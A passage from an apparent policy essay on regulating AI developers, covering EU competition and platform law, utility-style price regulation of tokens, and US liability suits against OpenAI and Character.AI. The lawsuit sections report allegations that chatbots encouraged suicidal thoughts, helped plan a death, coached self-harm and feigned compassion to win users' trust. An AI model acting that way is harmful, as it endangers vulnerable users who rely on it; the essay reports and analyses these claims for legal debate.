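The Commission turned to ordinary competition law instead. It opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and told Meta on February 9, 2026, that it might order interim measures requiring Meta to readmit the chatbots while the case continued. On April 15 it sent Meta a second set of charges about the same measures. The case was still open when the review appeared two weeks later. The Commission cites the case as an example of how competition law can deal with new behavior that the Act does not cover.

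This example is not very reassuring, because interim measures exist for emergencies and the Commission was still only proposing them after four months. The Commission opened a second AI case in December 2025, on Google's use of publishers' content for AI, and such cases usually take years.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Cloud computing has been on the Act's list since the beginning, but no cloud provider met the thresholds, according to the providers themselves. The Act counts business users and end users separately, and a company that rents servers from a cloud provider does not clearly belong to either group. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in order to designate them anyway. On December 8, 2026, it announced that it had designated both, making them the first cloud gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission designates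 Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026), the Commission's reasons were that businesses in many industries depend on the two clouds to run their services, and that Amazon and Microsoft have led the European market for nearly two decades. Both companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood expects the main changes to be easier data transfer and more freedom to switch between software services offered through the clouds. A third investigation, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing at all, is due to end by about May 2027. The designation cases did not cover Google's cloud.

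Sitaraman and Ali recommended roughly this order of priorities, with the cloud before the models. Putting the cloud first may also affect access to models indirectly, since Amazon resells Claude and Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through their clouds. If the designations extend to these resale services, Amazon and Microsoft would have less freedom to tie a model to their other products. But a gatekeeper cannot resell a model if the developer refuses to supply it.

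### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act covers harm to users and the public, and leaves commercial access to the Digital Markets Act. ChatGPT came under the Digital Services Act first because that law's threshold is 45 million monthly users, with no test of market value and no three-year wait. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine.

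Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, had argued for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine three years earlier. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was then about to gain access to the web. OpenAI's own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, so the designation was not very surprising.

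OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks including illegal content, harm to minors, effects on physical and mental wellbeing, and threats to elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, publish reports and open some of its data to researchers. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

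It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them as applying to the search function, which only part of ChatGPT's audience uses. A question about tonight's election results probably triggers a search, but hours of conversation about feeling hopeless may never trigger one, even though that conversation carries the greater risk to mental health. When it reviews OpenAI's first risk assessment, the Commission will have to choose between a narrow reading that leaves out much of what worries people about chatbots and a broad one that stretches the idea of a search engine a long way.

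Claude is not designated as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, and businesses that use models through an API are not users of a search engine, so the Act does little to help or harm them or Anthropic.

### The AI Act's duties for model makers

The third law, the AI Act, is the only one of the three that regulates foundation models directly. It applies to makers of general-purpose models regardless of market share, so it covers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2025, makers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. The summary provides some of the disclosure that Cohen wants.

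The AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models passed some time ago. The developer must test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission that the model has reached the threshold, but doesn't need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand changes or, in serious cases, withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

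Under the AI Act, Anthropic must give a European coding company an accurate description of Claude, but it may refuse to sell access to that company. The Digital Markets Act deals with access but sets no general standard for how safe a gatekeeper's model must be. A European legislator who wanted both open access and safe models would have to use two laws whose tests for coverage have almost nothing in common.

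### Too late or too early

Those who think the Commission has moved too slowly can point to its timetable. It opened the Android proceeding in January 2026, and users will get most of the changes about a year and a half later. In the meantime, Google can keep building an audience for Gemini, and people used to one assistant may not look for another. The cloud designations took just over a year, and the duties will begin six months after that. Many respondents to the consultation wanted firmer and faster enforcement of the existing rules. A large number also wanted new rules, including a category for generative AI and a duty to share chat histories or even a model's parameters.

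On the other side, a smaller group told the European Commission that the AI sector was highly competitive and lacked the features that had caused trouble in other digital markets. Some added that it was too early to regulate such new services. Truth on the Market has made a similar argument about AI in general. The smaller group included gatekeepers and organizations affiliated with them, who would bear the cost of new duties, which is a reason to check their argument against other evidence. For models, the argument is mostly supported by shifting market shares and the short time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed ones.

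The argument is much weaker for distribution. Competition among model developers does not give any of them access to an Android phone's microphone while the screen is off, and a better model would not have got a chatbot back onto WhatsApp. In both cases, the owner of an older, entrenched product could use it to favor its own AI. The Commission seems to have been right to start with distribution, and the complaint about its speed is stronger than the one about its choice of targets.

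Sharing model parameters is the least convincing of the proposed additions. A developer that had to hand over its parameters would lose most of the reward for training the model and could not take them back if a recipient misused them.

### Conduct rules without a license or a tariff

De Streel's comparison between European platform law and utility law fits the Android decision fairly well, because the decision specifies equal treatment and interconnection in as much engineering detail as a telephone regulator would. The two differ mostly in what the company gets in return. A traditional utility often had a protected territory and prices meant to cover its costs, and a railroad was paid for carrying a competitor's freight. Google gets no protected territory and has to open Android's features free of charge.

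Google can probably tolerate sharing Gemini's existing Android features with rivals, since it has already built most of them and earns its money from Android in other ways. The more serious concern is its incentive to build new ones. If ChatGPT gets every improvement to Gemini on Android on the same day, Google has less reason to make improvements that depend on the phone, or may try to move them into its data centers, where the decision might not apply to them. The Commission expects more innovation from the companies that gain access. Neither effect will be measurable before late 2027.

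European law also has no equivalent of a broadcaster's license for platforms or AI developers. Gatekeepers entered their markets freely and acquired duties once they were large. A new AI developer can do the same, subject to the AI Act's safety duties, without an official having to find that the market needs another supplier. This avoids one of the worst practices of utility regulation, which was to protect existing companies from new ones.

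The Commission regulates prices only in specific cases. It has set a price of zero for Android's features and a pricing formula for search data, and it can require fair terms from app stores. None of the three laws lets it decide what OpenAI or Anthropic may charge for an API call.

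## Selling AI by the meter and the regulation of its price

In the United States, too, developers set their own API prices. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water and that people would "buy it from us on a meter." He was speaking on March 11, 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. According to *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* (2026), he expected every model provider's business to come down to "selling tokens," or small units of text.

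### What a meter leaves out

Altman was describing a way of charging that developers already use for their APIs. Metering a customer's use does not limit the price of each unit or oblige the seller to serve anyone. Electricity customers have those protections because of state commissions. *The Hidden Regulators*, from NYU's CSMaP, explains that these commissions set utilities' prices, approve their infrastructure upgrades and make rules for how they operate. A utility doesn't need a meter, since some American cities have long charged households a flat fee for water.

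At the same event, Altman raised a problem that utility law tries to solve. He warned that if computing power ran short, either the price would climb and AI would go "to rich people," or society would decide how to use it through central planning (The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*, 2026). He thinks central planning almost always goes badly and would rather "flood the market." He also hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter," a phrase from the energy industry that, he admitted, "didn't quite work" there (Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*).

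More supply would help, but data centers take years to build, and someone has to ration computing power in the meantime. Developers do this now, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf. Altman describes a choice between high prices and central planning, which leaves out this private rationing.

### The case for regulating price and access

Huber and Buck made an early case for the utility label in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (July 2025), likening foundation models to electric infrastructure. They begin with dangers and jobs, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats and calling for a public jobs program for displaced workers alongside utility regulation. The comparison supports price control only if people come to depend on AI as they do on electricity and cannot easily change suppliers.

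In June 2026, Reuters columnist Mike Dolan suggested that AI companies might become "quasi-utilities," meaning companies partly owned by the government. Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump had both raised this idea. Public ownership would not by itself protect customers from high prices, because a government that owned half of OpenAI's shares would profit from them.

Sitaraman gives a more direct economic reason for regulating price. When a utility is reliable and charges fair prices, people are more willing to invest in the businesses that depend on it. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one developer's model may find it expensive to switch, and the developer could raise its price when the contract is renewed. Price regulation would limit the increase.

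The case for guaranteed access is mostly about households. If AI tutoring or medical advice becomes an ordinary part of life, lawmakers may not want a shortage to limit it to the rich, as Altman warned it could. Both arguments depend on how hard it is to do without a particular developer, and businesses currently have several to choose from.

### How a commission would set the price

American states developed cost-of-service regulation largely for electricity. The Flaw's *Overcharged* (2026) describes how the first electric companies strung duplicate wires across the same cities. States generally responded by giving one company a territory to itself and having a commission limit its earnings there. The commission calculates how much revenue the company needs in a year:

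required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital employed

Operating costs include wages, fuel and repairs. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over its useful life. The last term pays lenders and shareholders for money they have invested and not yet recovered. The commission divides the total by expected sales to get an average price, in a hearing called a rate case. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes one such hearing, in which utilities stressed reliability, consumer advocates pushed for affordability, and commissioners asked whether the proposed increases were prudent.

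Suppose that a developer has $30 billion of annual operating costs and $40 billion of capital, all of it in chips, and that the commission allows a 10% return. If the commission expects the chips to last five years, annual depreciation is $8 billion and the return is $4 billion, so required revenue is $42 billion. If it expects them to last two years, depreciation is $20 billion and required revenue is $54 billion. If the developer sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year, the price per million tokens is $4.20 with the five-year estimate and $5.40 with the two-year estimate.

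The company has the same chips, staff and electricity bill in both cases. The price differs by 29% only because the commission made a different guess about how long the chips would stay useful.

Either guess could be wrong. If the commission assumed the chips would last five years and better ones made them worthless after two, the company would still have $24 billion to recover. The commission could add that to later bills, so that customers paid for chips nobody was using, or make shareholders take the loss. If it assumed two years and the chips kept working, the price would drop to $3 in the third year, and the early customers would have paid for equipment that served the later ones. Commissions that regulate power companies have long records to go by because transformers last for decades, but AI chips improve too quickly for such records to build up.

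Training costs are just as hard to fit into the formula. A commission could treat a training run as an operating cost, which customers repay within the year, or as capital, which they repay with a return over the model's life. It would also have to divide the cost of one run among the developer's chatbot, coding agent and API. Telephone regulators argued for decades about how to divide the cost of a single line between local and long-distance calls.

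These problems would shrink if the cost of intelligence converged toward the cost of the electricity used to produce it. *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026) summarizes Altman's vision in these terms. State commissions would then already control much of the price of AI through the price of power. But chips would have to become very cheap first, and Goldstein and Salib note that Nvidia's profit margins remain high.

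### The incentive to overbuild

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that rate-of-return regulation can reward a company for owning too much equipment. The regulator sets the allowed profit as a percentage of the company's capital, so a company with more capital may earn more.

Suppose the commission allows a 10% return but investors would accept 8%. An unnecessary $10 billion data center adds $1 billion a year to the allowed return. Shareholders gain $200 million a year more than they require, and customers pay for the building. But if an engineer finds a way to save $1 billion a year on electricity, the commission passes the saving on to customers at the next rate case.

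The Averch–Johnson effect depends on an allowed return that exceeds what investors require. If the commission sets the return too low, the company has a reason to build too little. Economists have found mixed evidence of the effect at electricity companies, but the debate continues. Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026), which favors public power, blames the current system for inefficient building and rate increases, and reports that utilities requested a record $31 billion in increases in 2025. But Scott Aaronson, a former secretary of a council that links electricity companies with the federal government, argues in *Don't gut the utility model just as we need it most* (2026) that lower returns would not reduce bills and would leave the grid more fragile.

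For an AI developer, the effect would probably appear first in the choice between renting and owning computing power. Anthropic rents much of what it uses. Rent is an operating cost and earns no return under the formula, so a regulated Anthropic would have a reason to buy data centers even where renting was cheaper. If the commission counted training as capital, the developer might also train larger models than its customers needed.

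At present, if a developer builds a data center and nobody uses it, its investors bear most of the loss. Under cost-of-service regulation, the developer's customers would usually bear that loss once the commission had approved the project. This is a drawback even during a shortage, when some overbuilding might seem welcome.

### Developers that spend more than they earn

Price regulation usually aims to stop a company from earning too much. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported from the company's securities filing. Its revenue fell about 3% short of its costs, before any return for investors, so a commission that accepted all those costs would have raised Anthropic's prices.

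A commission would have had to raise OpenAI's prices far more for the company to break even. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it would have needed to more than double its prices on the same sales. Much of its spending goes into research and growth, so the loss does not mean that OpenAI loses money on each answer. A commission would have to decide how much today's customers should pay toward future models.

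Anthropic's filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly. A commission that approved them as prudent would be accepting the company's growth forecast on behalf of Anthropic's customers.

Those customers could leave, however, which most electricity customers can't easily do. Suppose half the customers in the invented example move to a competitor or an open-weight model, and operating costs also fall by half. If the commission expects the chips to last two years, required revenue falls only from $54 billion to $39 billion, so the price rises from $5.40 to $7.80 per million tokens. More customers would then leave. To guarantee that a developer recovered its costs, a legislature might have to protect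 it from competition, which would defeat the purpose of rules meant to help start-ups.

A price cap is simpler, because it sets a maximum without promising to cover the company's costs. A cap below current prices would deepen Anthropic's losses unless the company cut its spending or sold much more. Anthropic might respond by limiting use, offering a weaker model at the capped price or training less. A cap at current prices would do nothing at first. It would matter if developers were selling cheaply to win customers and planned to raise prices later, as Vipra and Korinek feared. But investors may be funding today's losses because they expect higher profits later, and a cap would make them less willing to do so.

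A developer that challenged a price cap in court might get less constitutional protection than it expected. Regulators generally have to set prices that give a company a chance to earn a reasonable return. But in 1945 the Supreme Court let California cut a failing San Francisco streetcar company's fare from seven cents to six, reasoning that the due process clause does not restore value a business has already lost to economic forces. A developer that had never made a profit would have a hard time proving that the cap had ruined it.

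### Who chooses which research to pay for

Goldstein and Salib worry most about innovation. As they describe utility regulation, the government either sets quality standards for one approved monopolist or asks companies to bid for the right to supply a product that meets its specifications. Either way, officials have to decide in advance what a good model is. Goldstein and Salib expect them to do this badly, but add that everyone is bad at forecasting AI. Leading researchers disagree about which methods will work, so many companies have to make large bets, most of which will fail.

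The difficulty of handling failed training runs is a strong objection to reviewing a developer's costs. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model that turns out to be useless. If the commission refuses to let the company charge customers for it, the company will probably stick to safer methods. If the commission approves every failure, it is not controlling costs. Power companies have expensive failures too, but they mostly buy equipment that engineers already understand.

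Goldstein and Salib also imagine a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A second railroad could soon have built the same line for much less and competed on price. Cost-of-service regulation would work poorly in such an industry, because the first railroad's approved price would still reflect what it had paid for its track. The first railroad would lose its customers or ask the regulator to keep the second one out.

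Goldstein and Salib offer a scenario for 2045 in which four leading developers each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue. A commission that eliminated all that profit would lower prices by only about 1%. The scenario assumes the competition that Goldstein and Salib predict, so it isn't evidence for that prediction. If one developer had a lasting margin of 40%, price regulation could lower prices much more.

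### Price rules without a rate case

The objection is weaker against lighter rules. Sitaraman writes that public utility regulation was "never a single blueprint," and a legislature can adopt one of its tools without full rate-setting.

The easiest price regulation to adopt is a duty to publish prices, like the one for railroads. California considered such a rule for AI in SB 1047, a safety bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As introduced, the bill would have required developers that sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule for a given level of quality and quantity. It would also have prohibited unlawful discrimination and noncompetitive conduct in setting prices or access. Operators of large computing clusters would have had the same duties, but could have given discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

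The pricing clause in SB 1047 would have let each developer set its own price level and offer volume discounts, as long as it charged the same price for equal purchases. Unlike the Vanderbilt draft, it would have applied only to the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after a debate mostly about safety, so the pricing rule was never tested.

Price caps can also work without a yearly review of costs. When Britain privatized British Telecom in 1984, it let the company raise a group of prices by no more than inflation minus 3%. The company kept any further savings until the next review, so it had a reason to cut costs and little to gain from unnecessary equipment. The formula relied on a reasonable guess about how quickly telephone costs would fall. For AI, a 3% annual reduction would be trivial, because OpenAI cut its input price by seven-eighths in 2025.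 Requiring a much larger reduction could ruin a developer if progress slowed.

A price cap on AI also needs a fair unit. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever sells it, but a token from a strong model is worth more than one from a weak model, and some models use more tokens for the same task. At $5 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs one cent and a 10,000-token answer costs five. A developer could obey a per-token cap and still charge more for each answer by selling a model that produces longer reasoning.

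Capping price increases on models already on sale might be better. A developer could set any price for a new model but could not raise it for, say, a year. This would protect a business that had just built a product on the model, and the regulator would not have to estimate the developer's costs. The law would have to stop the developer from withdrawing the model early to escape the cap.

A different rule could limit the squeeze on outside tools such as Cursor by barring the developer from charging less for a typical task in its own application than through its API. To enforce it, the regulator would need usage records but would not have to make judgments about chip life or failed research.

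Universal service concerns who gets access at all. Altman has proposed "universal basic compute," which Quartz reports would give every citizen tokens to spend, sell or donate. Giving each of roughly 260 million American adults a million tokens a month would take about 3 quadrillion tokens a year and cost about $13 billion at the invented price of $4.20 per million. Taxpayers could pay, or developers could charge other customers more, as telephone companies once did to keep rural service cheap. Charging other customers more would raise costs for the start-ups that neutrality rules are supposed to help.

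OpenAI already offers a free version of ChatGPT, but it can reduce or end it at any time. A universal service law would require a minimum level of service, and the legislature would have to specify both how capable the model must be and how many tokens each person gets.

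## The lawsuits against OpenAI and who should pay for harm

A commission that set the price of AI would have to decide how much of the cost of injuries to pass on to customers. American courts are still deciding who bears that cost. By the unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI faced about 80 injury suits and state enforcement suits in mid-October 2026. Many raise the question of whether a chatbot's maker is a host, which is usually not liable for what its users write, or a manufacturer, which is liable when a defective product hurts someone.

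### The Character.AI ruling

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first major case, against Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of them. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human, failed to check users' ages and exposed a child to sexual conversations. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and, she alleged, contributed to the underlying technology.

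Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, and that product liability law did not apply to its app because the app was a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech, because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is a foundation model that generates text.) She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

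That distinction will be hard to maintain. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A model's tendency to agree with a despairing user also results from how the company trained it, but it reaches the user only through the model's words.

The ruling also matters for companies that sell models through an API, because Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, much as a brake manufacturer can be liable for a crash in another company's car. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

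### Raine and the other injury suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, they would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that OpenAI was careless. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. This may be their most useful allegation, since a design claim is much stronger when the plaintiff can show that the company already had a safer design.

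OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blames his misuse of the service (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025) and lists Section 230 among its defenses. The referrals support OpenAI's argument about causation, but they also help the parents' case because they suggest that the system detected the danger many times and the conversations continued anyway.

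The case has moved slowly. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), a judge grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The judge had only begun to plan how to handle the suits.

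Some lawsuits claim that what ChatGPT told one person led to another person's harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, while a federal suit by his estate concerns his own (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim argues in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

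### The suits by state attorneys general

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give advice on self-harm and violence. It also alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release, cut months of safety testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Altman is also a defendant. Several counts rely on Florida's consumer protection law. Others accuse OpenAI of negligence or seek to hold it strictly liable for a defective product.

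OpenAI responded that its products had built-in protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age (Sky News, *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, 2026). It moved the case to federal court in July, partly because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's privacy. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). She did not decide whether Florida's claims were sound.

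Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, before any damages.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while feigning compassion to win users' trust. OpenAI answers that its version for teenagers has extra safeguards and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight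 states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average gives little information about the few who use it for hours. OpenAI also wants states to write rules for the whole industry instead of suing one company.

These cases are at an early stage. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). That demand goes far beyond what consumer protection law usually covers, and a state trial judge would be poorly equipped to supervise compliance. California followed in November with a suit that accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

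Consumer protection law lets a state avoid much of the argument over whether OpenAI is a host or a manufacturer. If Iowa proves that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, it does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 should not matter either, because the advertisements were OpenAI's own words. Similar claims against Meta over social media and teenagers led to an $18 billion settlement in August. However, civil penalties generally go to the state, so an injured user may still have to sue separately to recover anything.

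### Section 230, element by element

Under Section 230, no one who runs an "interactive computer service" can be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider." Courts divide this into three requirements, and a company must meet all three to get immunity.

The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service. The definition covers almost any website or app that lets many people reach a server, so ChatGPT easily qualifies.

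For Section 230 to apply, the lawsuit must also treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A claim that Facebook should have removed a libelous post does this, but a claim about a product's design may not. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to apply Section 230 to the state's claims about TikTok features that keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). The Raines' claim that OpenAI should have ended dangerous conversations might also survive as a claim about product design.

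Finally, the information must come from someone else, a requirement that chatbots fit badly. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. Suppose ChatGPT tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together. The patient wrote the question, and thousands of other people wrote the medical pages in the training data, but OpenAI's model generated the answer.

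Jess Miers, a technology lawyer, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect chatbots. A model writes nothing until a user prompts it, and it builds its answers from patterns in other people's writing. Courts have protected search engines whose software automatically edits web pages into short excerpts. Courts also ask whether a company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and a user who asks for a false story about a neighbor has arguably supplied the unlawful part.

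This argument works fairly well when a chatbot quotes a web page or tidies up a user's own text, but it is much weaker for the answer about the drugs. A search engine's excerpt comes from a page whose author the victim can sue. A chatbot's original answer may have no other author, so if OpenAI were immune, the patient might have nobody to sue.

Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect what a chatbot composes. Courts are not bound by what legislators say decades after passing a law, but the text of Section 230 supports Wyden and Cox's reading.

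A developer can win a lawsuit without immunity, as OpenAI did in May 2025. A Georgia judge ruled for the company after ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

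### Bills that would settle the question

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 immunity from claims about generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would go further by defining AI systems as products. People could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue. A developer could not use its contracts to waive these rights. A business that built on an AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has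 not enacted it.

The AI LEAD Act would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, but the Raines would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused their son's death. Senator Cynthia Lummis took nearly the opposite approach in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from many suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain technical information. The professional would stay responsible to the patient or client. Congress has enacted neither bill.

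### How utility status can lower liability

Utility regulation could protect AI developers from lawsuits, although the people who propose it usually want to restrain them. A regulated company files its prices and terms of service with a commission in a document called a tariff. Courts generally treat an approved tariff as binding on every customer, even those who have never read it. Many tariffs excuse the company from liability for ordinary negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and leave it liable only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

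The usual justification for limiting a utility's liability is that it helps a commission keep rates low, because the company will not have to pay for every loss that follows a failure. In a 1921 case about an error in a telegram, the Supreme Court enforced Western Union's limit on liability because it was part of the lawful rate. Customers could have paid more for the company to repeat the message and check it.

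AI developers already limit their liability by contract, but a judge can refuse to enforce private terms that are grossly unfair. Florida challenges OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it consumer terms on this ground. The same terms would be harder to challenge once a commission had approved them.

New York's highest court gave utilities more protection in Strauss v. Belle Realty (1985). Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building during New York City's 1977 blackout. A jury in an earlier case had found that Consolidated Edison's gross negligence caused the blackout, so the tariff could not protect the company. But Strauss bought electricity from the company only for his apartment, and his landlord bought it for the stairs. The court feared that the company would face ruinous liability if everyone hurt in the dark could sue, so it held that the company owed Strauss no duty on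 the stairs.

By that reasoning, a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty model might have no claim against the developer, because the doctor, not the patient, would be the customer. The court's fear about the number of claims also applies to a model with hundreds of millions of users, since one error can affect many of them at once.

Telephone companies are also protected from liability for what callers say. In the early 1970s, a man in New York used leased telephone equipment to play recorded attacks on a bishop to anyone who called. The bishop alleged that the telephone company knew about the recordings, but the state's highest court ruled in 1974 that the company had not published them. The company had supplied the equipment and had no part in writing the message.

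### Passengers and wildfires

Other utility rules are stricter than ordinary negligence law. Judges traditionally made railroads pay for almost any loss of the goods they carried, even when the railroad was not at fault. They also required carriers to take more than ordinary care of passengers. California still requires "the utmost care and diligence," although New York went back to reasonable care in 1998. The stricter rule made sense because passengers depended on the carrier for their safety. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicine is in a somewhat similar position, but can also ask a pharmacist.

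California is stricter still when power lines start fires. The state constitution requires compensation when public works damage private property, and courts have applied this to privately owned electric utilities. A utility can therefore owe money for burned homes even if it took reasonable care. One reason courts give is that a utility can spread the cost among its customers. PG&E, the state's largest utility, entered bankruptcy in January 2019 with an estimated $30 billion in potential fire liabilities, including those from the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

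California responded that year by creating a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, funded roughly equally by utilities' shareholders and customers. The fund covers claims above a certain amount, and the commission later decides whether the utility must repay it. The commission starts by presuming that a utility with a state safety certificate acted reasonably, so a certificate can save shareholders a great deal of money while fire victims still get paid.

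In the blackout case, Strauss fell because the power was out, while in the wildfire case, homes near the Camp Fire burned because the company's equipment started the fire. An OpenAI outage that stops a business from working for a day is like the blackout, and a tariff could reasonably limit what the business recovers. A harmful answer is more like the fire. Classifying AI developers as utilities would not settle which rule applies, so a legislature would still have to choose between them.

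### Ball's proposal for a liability shield

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) bases a proposal for AI on the lenient side of utility law. He compares AI with railroads, electricity and the telephone, which he calls platform technologies, meaning foundations for countless other activities rather than hosts. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company that carried the fraudster's calls. Ball accepts that a power company should pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but he thinks it would make no sense to sue one because a customer misused electricity, since companies that had to pay for all such misuse would be paying for the harms of civilization itself.

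He thinks the problem is worse for AI because liability often depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. People use intelligence for everything, so almost any harm is foreseeable in some sense. He also expects lawyers to sue the richest company rather than the most culpable one. His example is Manus, an agent that a small Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone in America, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame.

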